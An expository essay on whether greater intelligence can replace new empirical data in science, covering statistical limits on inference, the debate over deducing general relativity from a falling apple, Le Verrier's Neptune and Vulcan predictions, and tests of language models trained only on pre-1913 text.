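# Whether greater intelligence can substitute for new empirical data in science

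## The question, and what limits inference from data

A scientific question can stay open for lack of observations or for lack of good reasoning about them. Researchers must wait ten years to learn the ten-year survival of patients on a new drug, unless they can infer it from something they can measure sooner. Such an inference is an example of substitution, which means using better reasoning to reach the same justified confidence in an answer with fewer new observations. How far substitution can go matters most in medicine, climate science and ecology, where a new data point can take a year or a decade to arrive and extra thinking can't speed it up. Statisticians have worked on parts of this problem for more than a century. Now that AI systems can do large amounts of reasoning, the problem also bears on how fast science as a whole could progress.

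### Intelligence as a factor of production

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put that larger question in economic terms in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He starts from the factors of production, inputs such as labour, land and capital. What one more unit of a factor adds (its marginal return) depends on the supply of the others. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what period. He lists five things that limit the return on intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from people and their institutions, and physical law.

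Amodei's example of the need for data is particle physics. Physicists are ingenious and have plenty of theories, but accelerators give them too few measurements to choose between those theories. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He offers no proof of this judgement, and nobody has shown that existing collision records contain nothing more to find. He illustrates intrinsic complexity with chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by about ten days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only ten more.

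Amodei does not think these caps are permanent. Given time, intelligence held back by a shortage of data might design an instrument that ends the shortage, or a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. He expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, and intelligence to find ways around more and more of them, though never around physical law. The AI he has in mind would work as a biologist does, choosing experiments and directing people or robots to run them, so he rejects the common complaint that AI can analyse biological data but cannot produce more or better data.

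As evidence, Amodei cites discoveries that might have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could serve as a general tool for editing genes. Amodei concludes that more and better researchers could speed up such discoveries tenfold or more. The CRISPR case only partly supports him, because laboratory work filled much of those 25 years. Microbiologists had to show that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and biochemists had to find out which molecules do the cutting. Some of the delay was a failure to think and some was the time experiments take, but we can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

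François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, doubts that intelligence can increase much further. In 2019 he defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills on unknown tasks, in the wording of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, the page for the benchmark he built on the idea. More recently he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, making a system smarter is like making a ball rounder, in that further improvement makes little difference past a certain point. Chollet grants that machines will have more speed, memory and recall than people, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

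The claim that greater intelligence can substitute for new data is about sample efficiency, or how much a method learns from each observation. If scientists already learn almost as much as possible from their data, a smarter reasoner would learn little more from the same data and could do little to reduce the need for new observations.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell accepts that the optimum exists and that people come close to it on the problems they evolved to solve. Those problems break into pieces small enough for a working memory of about seven items, but others do not. A person can write 500 variables in a notebook but can still think about only a few at a time, and so misses a pattern that involves all 500 together. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule influence one another at once. Researchers with supercomputers failed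 for decades to predict the shapes of proteins before AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, did so.

Towell also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. This part of the reply is weak because the average includes worlds with no regularity, so the theorem cannot show that people do badly in this one. AlphaFold is much better evidence that they do, though it learned from a large archive of structures measured in laboratories. It shows how much information people had failed to extract from existing data, but it doesn't show that science can do without data. Nobody has measured how far human scientists are from the optimum in general. The theoretical ideal that Towell names, Solomonoff induction, weights every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity, and no computer can run it.

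### Five routes to fewer observations

The dispute is hard to settle in the abstract because intelligence could replace data in several different ways, each with its own limits.

The simplest way to get more from existing data is better estimation. An estimator is a rule for turning data into a guess at an unknown quantity, such as averaging a hundred readings. Fresh data would give a slightly different guess, and the estimator's variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. The square root of the variance is the standard error. For the average of n independent readings, each with standard deviation σ (roughly, the typical distance of a single reading from the mean), the standard error is σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many readings. Bias is a systematic error in one direction, and collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce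 it.

To compare different methods and data sets, statisticians often use the effective sample size, which is the number of ordinary observations that would give the same precision. It can be far smaller than the number of rows in the data. Suppose a hospital takes 100 readings from each of 10 patients, and half of the variance in the readings comes from lasting differences between patients. The hospital can then estimate the average patient's reading about as precisely from these 1,000 readings as from single readings of 20 different people.

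A second way to reduce the need for new data is to use prior knowledge, meaning what is already known from other relevant evidence. Its value can also be measured in observations. Suppose a doctor wants to estimate the average blood pressure in a town. Individual readings have a standard deviation of 15 units, and surveys of similar towns put the average at 130, give or take 3. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining prior knowledge with new data, those surveys count for as much as 15²/3² = 25 readings. If the doctor then takes 25 readings, the estimate is as precise as one from 50 readings without the surveys. But if the town is unusual and its true average is 136, the combined estimate will tend to be near 133, and with so few readings the doctor could easily miss the error.

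Theory is the most compressed form of prior knowledge. If a law makes one quantity proportional to another, only the constant of proportionality is unknown, and one accurate measurement may be enough to find it. Theory also gives grounds for extrapolation, which is prediction for conditions unlike any in the data used to build a model. A curve that merely fits past data gives very poor grounds for that. But general laws do not supply particular facts, so someone who knew all of physics would still have to look to find out which fish live in a bay.

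Re-examining existing data means asking new questions of records already collected, without making new observations. Amodei's CRISPR story is partly about a failure to do this. Synthetic data come from a model or simulation rather than from measurement. They work well for Go because the rules define the game completely, so a computer can play itself millions of times without producing false data. A simulation of a patient or a fishery is only as accurate as the knowledge used to build it.

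The remaining route is to choose observations better. Amodei mentions this in a footnote, as learning more from a first round of experiments so that the second can go straight to the key questions. Suppose one section of a 1,024-section cable is broken. Testing the sections one after another takes about 512 tests on average. Checking whether the signal reaches the midpoint, then the midpoint of the faulty half, and so on, takes ten. This route still requires new observations, and some economists of science expect evidence to become the scarce input once reasoning is abundant.

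### Efficiency: the best estimator and no better

One can estimate the centre of a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that many measurement errors follow, with either the mean or the median (the middle value) of a set of readings. Both are right on average, but the mean is more precise. For n readings, each with variance σ², the variance of the mean is σ²/n, while that of the median, in large samples, is (π/2)σ²/n, about 1.57 times as large. Someone who uses the median therefore needs about 157 readings to match the precision of the mean of 100, so a better choice of estimator, which requires only thought, saves about 57 readings.

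By the Cramér-Rao bound, a theorem from the 1940s, any unbiased estimator has a variance of at least 1/(nI), where n is the number of readings and I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probability of a reading changes as the unknown value changes. For normally distributed readings with known σ, I equals 1/σ², so the bound is σ²/n. The mean of the readings has exactly this variance, so no unbiased method can do better with those 100 readings. A biased method can do better for some true values. For example, the rule "always answer 130" beats every other if the true value is 130. But a person would only have reason to use such a rule if they had prior knowledge about the value.

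How much less data an analyst could use than is now standard depends on how wasteful the current method is and on what the analyst knows about how the data are distributed. The difference can be large. When errors are spread evenly between fixed limits, as rounding errors are, the midpoint between the lowest and highest of 100 readings is as precise as the average of about 1,700. The Cramér-Rao bound does not cover this case, because its proof assumes that the range of possible readings does not depend on the unknown value. With normally distributed errors, the midpoint is far less precise than the average. Doing without the extra 1,600 or so readings therefore depends on knowing which kind of error one has, and an analyst who is wrong about that loses precision.

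### Information: what is not in the data

Ten yes-or-no answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 hypotheses. In general, k bits of data can single out at most one of 2ᵏ equally likely hypotheses. If there are N equally likely hypotheses and N is larger than 2ᵏ, no reasoner can have more than a 2ᵏ/N chance of naming the right one. The search for the broken cable section takes ten tests because each test halves the remaining candidates and so gives a full bit. Testing a single section out of 1,024 gives only about a hundredth of a bit, because the break is almost certainly elsewhere.

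Real answers contain errors, so scientists need more of them. If each answer is wrong at random one time in ten, it carries only about 0.53 bits, and reliably picking one hypothesis out of a million (20 bits) takes at least about 38 answers instead of 20.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a more everyday example. A man says that he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No mind, however intelligent, could work out the third sibling's sex from this statement, because it doesn't include that information. The essay uses the term "maximum inference" for the most that anyone could infer from a given body of data.

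Processing data cannot increase the information they carry about an unknown, a result called the data-processing inequality. Suppose an unknown X influences some data Y, and an analyst computes Z from Y alone, by any procedure. Then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y. Cleaning, averaging or modelling the data can at best preserve all the information about X, and may lose some. The same limit applies to synthetic data. If a researcher fits a simulator to 200 patients and then generates 200,000 artificial ones, the only information the artificial patients can carry about the disease comes from the 200 real patients and the medical knowledge the researcher built into the simulator.

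Yet people do learn things by processing data they already have. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Kolter and Wilson (2026) list the principle that deterministic transformations cannot increase information as one of three apparent paradoxes of information theory. They argue that the standard definitions of information don't account for the computation needed to extract it. They define a new quantity, epiplexity, as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It excludes whatever looks random to such an observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator. A short starting number fully determines that output, so an observer with unlimited computing power would find almost no information in it. Computation does create information when information is measured by what limited observers can learn.

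The two results are compatible. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* illustrates this with the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map already determines the answer, but finding it by trying every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the universe has existed. Human scientists and AI systems are all observers with limited computing power. The inequality limits what they could ever learn from a set of records, but they may be far from that limit, and better reasoning could bring them closer to it.

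### Identifiability: when more data do not help

Some questions stay open even with unlimited data, if the data are of the wrong kind. A question is identifiable if the kind of data at hand could, in principle, settle it. The usual obstacle is a confounder, a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, so that the two are correlated even if neither causes the other.

Suppose that half of a population takes a food supplement, and ten years later 60% of the takers are in good health, compared with 40% of the others. One explanation is that the supplement raises the chance of good health by 20 percentage points. But the same figures could arise if the supplement does nothing and people who are careful about their health are more likely to take it. Suppose half of the population is careful and half is careless. Careful people have a 70% chance of good health and careless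 people 30%, whether or not they take the supplement. Three quarters of the careful people take it, compared with one quarter of the careless. The share of takers in good health is then 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, and the share of the others is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%.

The two worlds produce the same table whatever the sample size. A larger sample only measures the 20-point gap more precisely. Even a harmful supplement could produce the same table. Suppose it lowered everyone's chance of good health by 10 points, from 80% for careful people and 30% for careless ones. If 80% of the careful and 20% of the careless took it, the figures would again be 60% and 40%.

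Separating the supplement's effect from that of carefulness takes a different kind of observation, or knowledge from elsewhere. If the records also showed who was careful, an analyst could compare careful takers with careful non-takers. If researchers assigned the supplement by coin toss, as in a randomised trial, carefulness would be equally common in both groups apart from chance. Chance aside, the gap between the groups would then be zero if the supplement were useless and 20 points if it worked. A trial with about 100 people in each group would detect a 20-point gap four times out of five. About 200 well-chosen observations can therefore help distinguish a useful supplement from a useless one, which a billion of the original records cannot do. Amodei makes this point when he writes that biology is short of data in quality more than in quantity. He sees a lack of data that isolate one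 effect from thousands of confounding ones, or that come from intervening in a process instead of watching it.

Greater intelligence cannot answer an unidentifiable question from the existing data, but it can still help. A more intelligent researcher could notice, before anyone spends money on more data of the same kind, that they would not settle the question, or could find a historical accident that assigned people to groups almost at random.

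### The loophole

All of these theorems hold prior knowledge fixed. They limit what can be inferred from one body of data under a set of assumptions, but a scientist is never confined to one. In the sibling puzzle of *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, the third sibling's sex can't be inferred from the sentence alone, but someone who has seen the family's photographs would easily know it. The essay argues that intelligence consists largely of such stored knowledge. On this view, a mind that starts from nothing needs a great deal of data, and one that seems to leap to a conclusion is reusing patterns that it learned earlier or that its designers or evolution built in. The essay disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could arrive at general relativity from a few frames of a falling apple.

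The limit on what we can infer about a question therefore depends on all the evidence anyone has, in every field, and on the theory that connects that evidence to the question. For most questions, that is far more evidence than the data set being analyzed. Researchers testing a new heart drug, for example, can also draw on a century of physiology, the chemistry of related compounds, and the records of millions of patients who took similar drugs. Nobody knows how much of this evidence is unused. We can't calculate the amount from the theorems, because we would first have to express everything known as probabilities, which no one can do.

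Amodei and his critics are in effect guessing how large that unused part is, and the only way to improve on a guess is to look at cases where somebody tried to use it. However, anyone can calculate the value of one kind of prior knowledge in advance.

### What a good prediction saves

Suppose researchers want to estimate the average of an outcome Y, such as the change in patients' kidney function over two years, and have a model that predicts Y for each patient at the start. Call the prediction X. The correlation ρ between X and Y measures how closely they follow a straight line, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 or −1 (a perfect one). Without the model, the average from n patients has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of Y across patients.

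With the model, the researchers can first remove the part of each outcome that was foreseeable. They subtract b(X − m), where m is the average prediction over the whole population and b is a number they are free to choose. The subtracted term averages zero, so the estimate stays on target. The variance of what remains is

σ² − 2bρσs + b²s²,

where s is the standard deviation of the predictions. This is smallest when b = ρσ/s, and it then equals σ²(1 − ρ²). To reach the precision that n patients gave before, the researchers need only (1 − ρ²)n.

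| Correlation ρ | Observations still necessary | Saving | 100 observations do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 9% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 49% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 81% | 526 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 90% | 1,026 |

A prediction of patients' outcomes reduces the number of patients a trial needs by ρ², the share of the variation in outcomes that the prediction accounts for. A mediocre prediction therefore helps very little, but the reduction grows faster as the prediction improves. Raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.95 nearly halves the number of patients still needed. No model can account for variation that comes from errors in measuring the outcome or from events after the prediction. If these cause a fifth of the variation, the reduction cannot exceed 80%.

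The rule requires researchers to know the average prediction for the whole population, which means running the model on many more people than they follow up. With ρ = 0.9, 19 measured outcomes are as informative as 100 only if predictions are available for a very large group; with predictions for just 100 people, they are as informative as about 55. A randomised trial does not need this larger group, because random assignment makes the average prediction the same in both groups except for chance, and the adjustment removes the chance difference. In a trial, however, the prediction must use only information from before the treatment began, or the adjustment may subtract part of the effect that the trial is meant to measure.

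The variance also depends on the multiplier b. Subtracting the full prediction from the outcome sets b to 1. If predictions and outcomes both have variance σ², the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which equals the outcome's own variance at ρ = 0.5 and is 40% higher at ρ = 0.3. Researchers can estimate a good b from the data with little loss of precision once they have more than a few dozen observations.

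The correlation must also hold among the people under study. A model that predicts well across all ages may predict poorly among 70-year-olds with the same diagnosis, because much of its accuracy came from distinguishing old people from young ones. The rule also covers only random error, so researchers must either measure outcomes in a random sample of people or assign the treatment at random. In the supplement example, a prediction of each person's health with ρ = 0.9 that ignored carefulness would let an analyst estimate the 20-point gap as precisely with a fifth of the records, but the gap would still be consistent with a supplement that has no effect.

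## General relativity and the planets: theory built on few observations

General relativity is the best-known case of a scientist developing a major theory from very little new data, so it is where we would most expect thought to replace observation. Between 1907 and 1915, Albert Einstein worked out that gravity is a curvature of space and time produced by matter. He made no measurements of his own, and most of the observations he relied on were decades old.

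### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made the boldest claim of this kind in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, people in a world with an average IQ of 140 receive a picture from another universe every ten years, coded in the flickering of stars. From a few pictures they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein fell far short of using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame, perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics but "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

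Detecting acceleration takes at least three frames, because two positions of the apple give only one speed and a third gives another to compare with it. Yudkowsky's reasons are that the laws of physics are fairly simple and that mathematicians invent the necessary structures without data. Bernhard Riemann, for example, described curved spaces in 1854, long before Einstein used them. Yudkowsky does not say that the frames contain evidence of curved spacetime.

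In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2023), a computational physicist, replied that inventing the theory is different from deducing it. A superintelligence might invent the equations while playing with mathematics, but a monkey at a typewriter could also write them down. To deduce them, the superintelligence would have to assign them a substantial probability because of what it observed. titotal argues only against the claim that it could deduce them.

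titotal argues that falling apples look like evidence against Newton's law of gravity, let alone Einstein's. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side move down and not towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. titotal puts the push of a gentle breeze on an apple at about 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger. To explain the fall by mutual attraction, a mind that had never heard of the Earth would have to suppose that something off-screen was about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. It would be simpler to suppose that things just accelerate downwards, or that the camera is in an accelerating rocket.

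In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a room, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. As titotal points out, nobody would set up such an experiment in front of a webcam by accident. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. No reasoner could have deduced general relativity from those pictures, because the theory played no part in producing them.

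Yudkowsky's defenders reply with an argument from simplicity. They appeal to Solomonoff induction, in which each explanation of the video is a program that could have generated it, and each extra bit of length halves the program's prior probability. A few frames can hold a megabyte of data, or 8 million bits, while the basic laws of physics might fit into a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. There are only about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ programs that short, against 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible megabyte files, so a short program would almost never match a given file by luck. The defenders argue that few short programs fit the video, and that general relativity could well be part of one of them. They add that its equations are short for a mind that finds curved geometry as natural as flat geometry.

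The weakness of this reply is that a program must reproduce the whole video, including the apple's shape and colour, the lighting, the camera and the random noise in the pixels, which takes far more than a kilobyte. Programs with different laws of motion can share this long description. A program in which everything speeds up downwards at the same rate would produce the same frames, and its law is shorter than Einstein's. The simplicity argument therefore gives some support to the idea that a superintelligence would invent general relativity early and keep it on a list of possible theories, but it doesn't answer titotal, who was arguing about deduction.

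The frames could do little to move the theory up that list, because general relativity and Newton's theory predict almost the same fall. For a fall from height h, their predictions differ by a fraction of about gh/c², where g is the acceleration of gravity and c the speed of light. For a fall of one metre this is 9.8/(3 × 10⁸)², or about 10⁻¹⁶, so the two theories disagree about the apple's position by about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton. The disagreement would be even smaller in three frames of ordinary video, during which an apple falls only about two centimetres from rest. A webcam that covers a metre with a thousand pixels locates the apple to about a millimetre, which is 10¹³ times too coarse to detect even the one-metre difference.

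Under Bayes' theorem, an observation multiplies the odds between two theories by how many times more probable one theory made that observation than the other did. Each frame of the apple changes the odds by about one part in 10¹³, and almost as often in the wrong direction as in the right one. Averaging many frames would eventually help, but random error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so it would take about 10²⁶ frames. At 30 frames a second, that is more than seven million times the age of the universe, and a slight distortion in the lens would still spoil the result. A superintelligence that ranked general relativity above Newton's theory after watching the apple must therefore have ranked it higher before watching.

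Yudkowsky's fictional scientists also need new data to choose between theories. After years of work on the first picture, they have two leading theories, and the first 128 bits of the second picture eliminate one of them. After the third picture, they have to make a major revision to the equations they had built on the remaining theory.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Nineteenth-century astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit precisely enough to show Newton's law failing, but for more than fifty years they could not tell that the law was at fault. Irregularities in Uranus's orbit had earlier led to the discovery of Neptune, so astronomers looked for unseen matter to explain Mercury's orbit too.

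By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity and the pull of the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier, a French astronomer, assumed that the law was right and that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated the unseen planet's position from the deviations. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle searched that part of the sky from Berlin and found Neptune the same night, within one degree of the predicted position. In England, John Couch Adams had independently reached a similar answer.

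Le Verrier was less accurate about the planet's distance and mass. He put its average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, when it is 30, and made it about twice as heavy as it is. A heavy planet far away and a lighter one nearer by pull on Uranus in much the same way, so he could infer the planet's direction from the deviations much better than its distance or mass. Astronomers now had a reason to look for the planet in older records, which soon helped them correct its orbit. In 1847 they discovered that observers at Jérôme Lalande's observatory in Paris had recorded Neptune in 1795 and mistaken it for a star.

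Le Verrier next worked on Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier found that the perihelion was moving faster than their pull could explain. He put the excess at 38 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), which the American astronomer Simon Newcomb corrected to 43 in 1882. Le Verrier again assumed that Newton's law was right and proposed that a planet, or a group of small bodies, was orbiting inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault then reported that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier accepted this as the new planet, which became known as Vulcan.

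Vulcan does not exist. Two astronomers thought they had seen it during the solar eclipse of 1878, but others who searched during the same eclipse saw nothing. By 1908 astronomers from the Lick Observatory had photographed the sky around the Sun at three eclipses and found no body nearly large enough to disturb Mercury's orbit.

These two predictions come close to a controlled experiment on reasoning. Le Verrier applied the same law and method to the same kind of anomaly both times, and he was right about Neptune but wrong about Vulcan. More careful calculation would not have prevented the error, since his figure for Mercury was nearly correct. He was misled by prior knowledge, because Neptune had just shown that an unseen planet was a good explanation for such an anomaly. An orbital anomaly shows that something is missing from the calculation, but not whether it is an unseen body or a part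 of the law of gravity.

Other astronomers tried changing the law of gravity. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury would move as observed if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. The same change would have turned the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, and in 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out. Hugo von Seeliger suggested in 1906 that thinly spread dust near the Sun was pulling on Mercury. Hall could adjust the exponent, and Seeliger the amount of dust, until the result was 43 arcseconds, so getting the right answer was weak evidence for either idea.

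Astronomers now face a similar choice about galaxies, whose outer stars orbit too fast for the amount of visible matter. Either unseen matter is pulling on the stars or the law of gravity needs changing. Most astronomers favour unseen matter, but they rely on several other kinds of observation as well as the orbits.

### What Einstein knew

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists Einstein's starting points as Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, the constancy of the speed of light, the behaviour of bodies in free fall, and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. He also had Riemann's geometry and the many successes of Newton's law of gravity.

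The constancy of the speed of light showed that Newton's theory of gravity could not be quite right. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no difference between the speeds of light in different directions, although the Earth was moving through space. Einstein built special relativity on this constancy in 1905. In special relativity no influence can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance.

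The behaviour of falling bodies suggested a replacement for Newton's theory of gravity. A body's inertial mass is its resistance to acceleration, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's theory gives no reason for the two to be equal, but by 1890 Loránd Eötvös had shown that they agree to about one part in 20 million. Because they are equal, everything falls at the same rate, and a person in a freely falling lift feels no gravity. Einstein concluded in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within any small region. If the path of a falling body doesn't depend on what the body is made of, the path can be a property of space and time themselves. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann told him that Riemann and later mathematicians had worked out the geometry he needed.

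Newton's law supplied a further condition, which physicists call the Newtonian limit. Wherever gravity is weak and speeds are low, the new theory had to give almost the same results as the old one, because two centuries of astronomy had confirmed them. This condition also fixes the strength of gravity in Einstein's equations, so he had no constant left to adjust. For each orbit of a planet, the equations give an extra turn of

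6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, a the planet's average distance from it and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds.

Einstein relied on observations as well as reasoning to reach general relativity. In 1913 he and Grossmann published an earlier theory that also used curved spacetime, and the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival that Einstein took seriously. Nordström's theory agreed with special relativity, with the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, and with Newton's law in everyday conditions. The theories differed in their predictions for Mercury's orbit and for starlight passing the edge of the Sun.

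| Theory | Mercury's extra turn, arcseconds per century | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge, arcseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 0.87, if light falls as matter does |
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 |
| Einstein, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |

A single old number was therefore enough to favour the theory of 1915 over the other three, without any new observation. Intelligence did substitute for new data here, but each of the few facts Einstein needed had taken years of measurement to establish. Le Verrier had derived the number from records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun between 1697 and 1848, along with hundreds of other sightings. To isolate the 43 arcseconds, astronomers had to subtract about 530 for the pull of the other planets and about 5,000 for a slow wobble of the Earth's axis.

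The dates also give a rough idea of how much time better thinking could have saved. All the observations on Einstein's list were in print by 1890. The remaining work was theoretical and included some of the mathematics of curved spaces, which Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita set out in full in 1900. A much more capable physicist might have found general relativity up to 25 years before Einstein did. Before 1859, that physicist would have had no anomaly in Mercury's orbit to check the theory against.

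### Testing the theory

Einstein knew the figure of 43 arcseconds in advance, and he gave up his 1913 theory partly because it failed to produce it. A sceptic could say that he kept changing theories until one fitted. The bending of starlight was a better test because nobody had measured it yet.

Einstein might also have failed this test a few years earlier. In 1911 he had predicted only about half the bending that he predicted in 1915. A German expedition travelled to Crimea to check the earlier prediction at the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and Russia interned the team. If they had succeeded, their photographs would probably have contradicted him.

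On 29 May 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun from Sobral in Brazil and from Príncipe, an island off West Africa. The best Sobral plates showed starlight bending by 1.98 arcseconds at the Sun's edge and the Príncipe plates showed 1.61, with probable errors of 0.12 and 0.30. A third set, from a Sobral telescope that had lost its focus, gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, and the astronomers set it aside. Critics have since wondered whether they did so because they wanted Einstein to be right. In 1979 the Royal Greenwich Observatory measured those plates again with modern equipment and obtained 1.55, with an error of about 0.34. Better analysis had recovered evidence for Einstein from the poor plates.

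*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts that Einstein applied his equations to the whole universe in 1917 and found that a universe containing matter could not stay still. He refused to believe this, so he added a term, the cosmological constant, to allow a static universe. In 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that the light of distant galaxies is stretched in proportion to their distance, as it would be in an expanding universe. If Einstein had trusted his original equations, he could have predicted the expansion twelve years before Hubble's result. Cosmologists removed the constant, but put it back after astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion is speeding up. The constant can take any value in the equations, including zero, so only observation could determine the right one.

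### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed testing AI by training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) proposed a more general version in *The Einstein Test*, in which an AI system receives the knowledge that preceded a great discovery and has to make the discovery again.

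Such a test would measure the model's ability, not whether the evidence was sufficient. Einstein already showed that it was, since no decisive new observation arrived between 1911 and 1915. A 1911 cutoff also makes the task easier, because special relativity and Einstein's idea about falling bodies were already in print. An earlier cutoff would better show how much sooner the theory could have been found.

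Philip Ball described the first attempts in *Nature*, and Zhang Jiaxin (2026) summarised them for a Chinese newspaper in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. The most direct came from Michael Hla, an independent researcher, who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and hoped it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it the lift thought experiment and descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Once, the model answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Usually it failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics but didn't connect the phenomena.

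Hla's prompts contain hints that make any success hard to interpret. Einstein himself used the lift thought experiment to reach general relativity, so including it in a prompt gives the model the central insight. Even a plain list of observations is a hint, because someone writing a prompt today can pick the effects that turned out to matter, while a physicist in 1900 knew of hundreds of unexplained effects and could not tell which ones did. Failure despite such hints is still informative, at least about this model.

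Another problem is that later text can leak into the training data, and even one paragraph about curved spacetime could invalidate Hassabis's test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. That cutoff falls after relativity, so the model cannot be used for this test, but it shows how hard a cutoff is to enforce. Although they filtered the text for anachronisms, the model still had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later facts can enter through books catalogued under the wrong date and modern introductions to old works. Modern AI transcription software also sometimes inserts them when transcribing old pages.

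Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, developed a way to check whether later text had leaked into the training data of their model, TypewriterLM. They measured how improbable descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 were under the model. Without leaks, events after the cutoff should be more improbable, and the scores did rise around the cutoff date. The researchers also asked the model questions about the events, since a correct answer about something after 1913 points to a leak. These checks can detect leakage in general, but they can't establish that the training data contained no sentence about relativity.

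The models are also small, and the supply of old text limits how large they can become. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). The Ranke-4B models, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens. Much of the text is also in poor condition. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. They estimate they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

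Current models are much better at physics. The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague from Google DeepMind collected 50 unpublished physics problems that would each take an expert about a day. In November 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% of them. The score later rose to 49 out of 50 after the experts rechecked their answers and found mistakes, according to *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Chang, 2026), the Russian translation of a New York Times article. But these models have all read about relativity, as has any model that has read enough to be a strong physicist with present training methods. Einstein did not need so much text. Someone who read for eight hours a day for thirty years would get through about 1.3 billion words, roughly a thirtieth of what TypewriterLM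 learned from.

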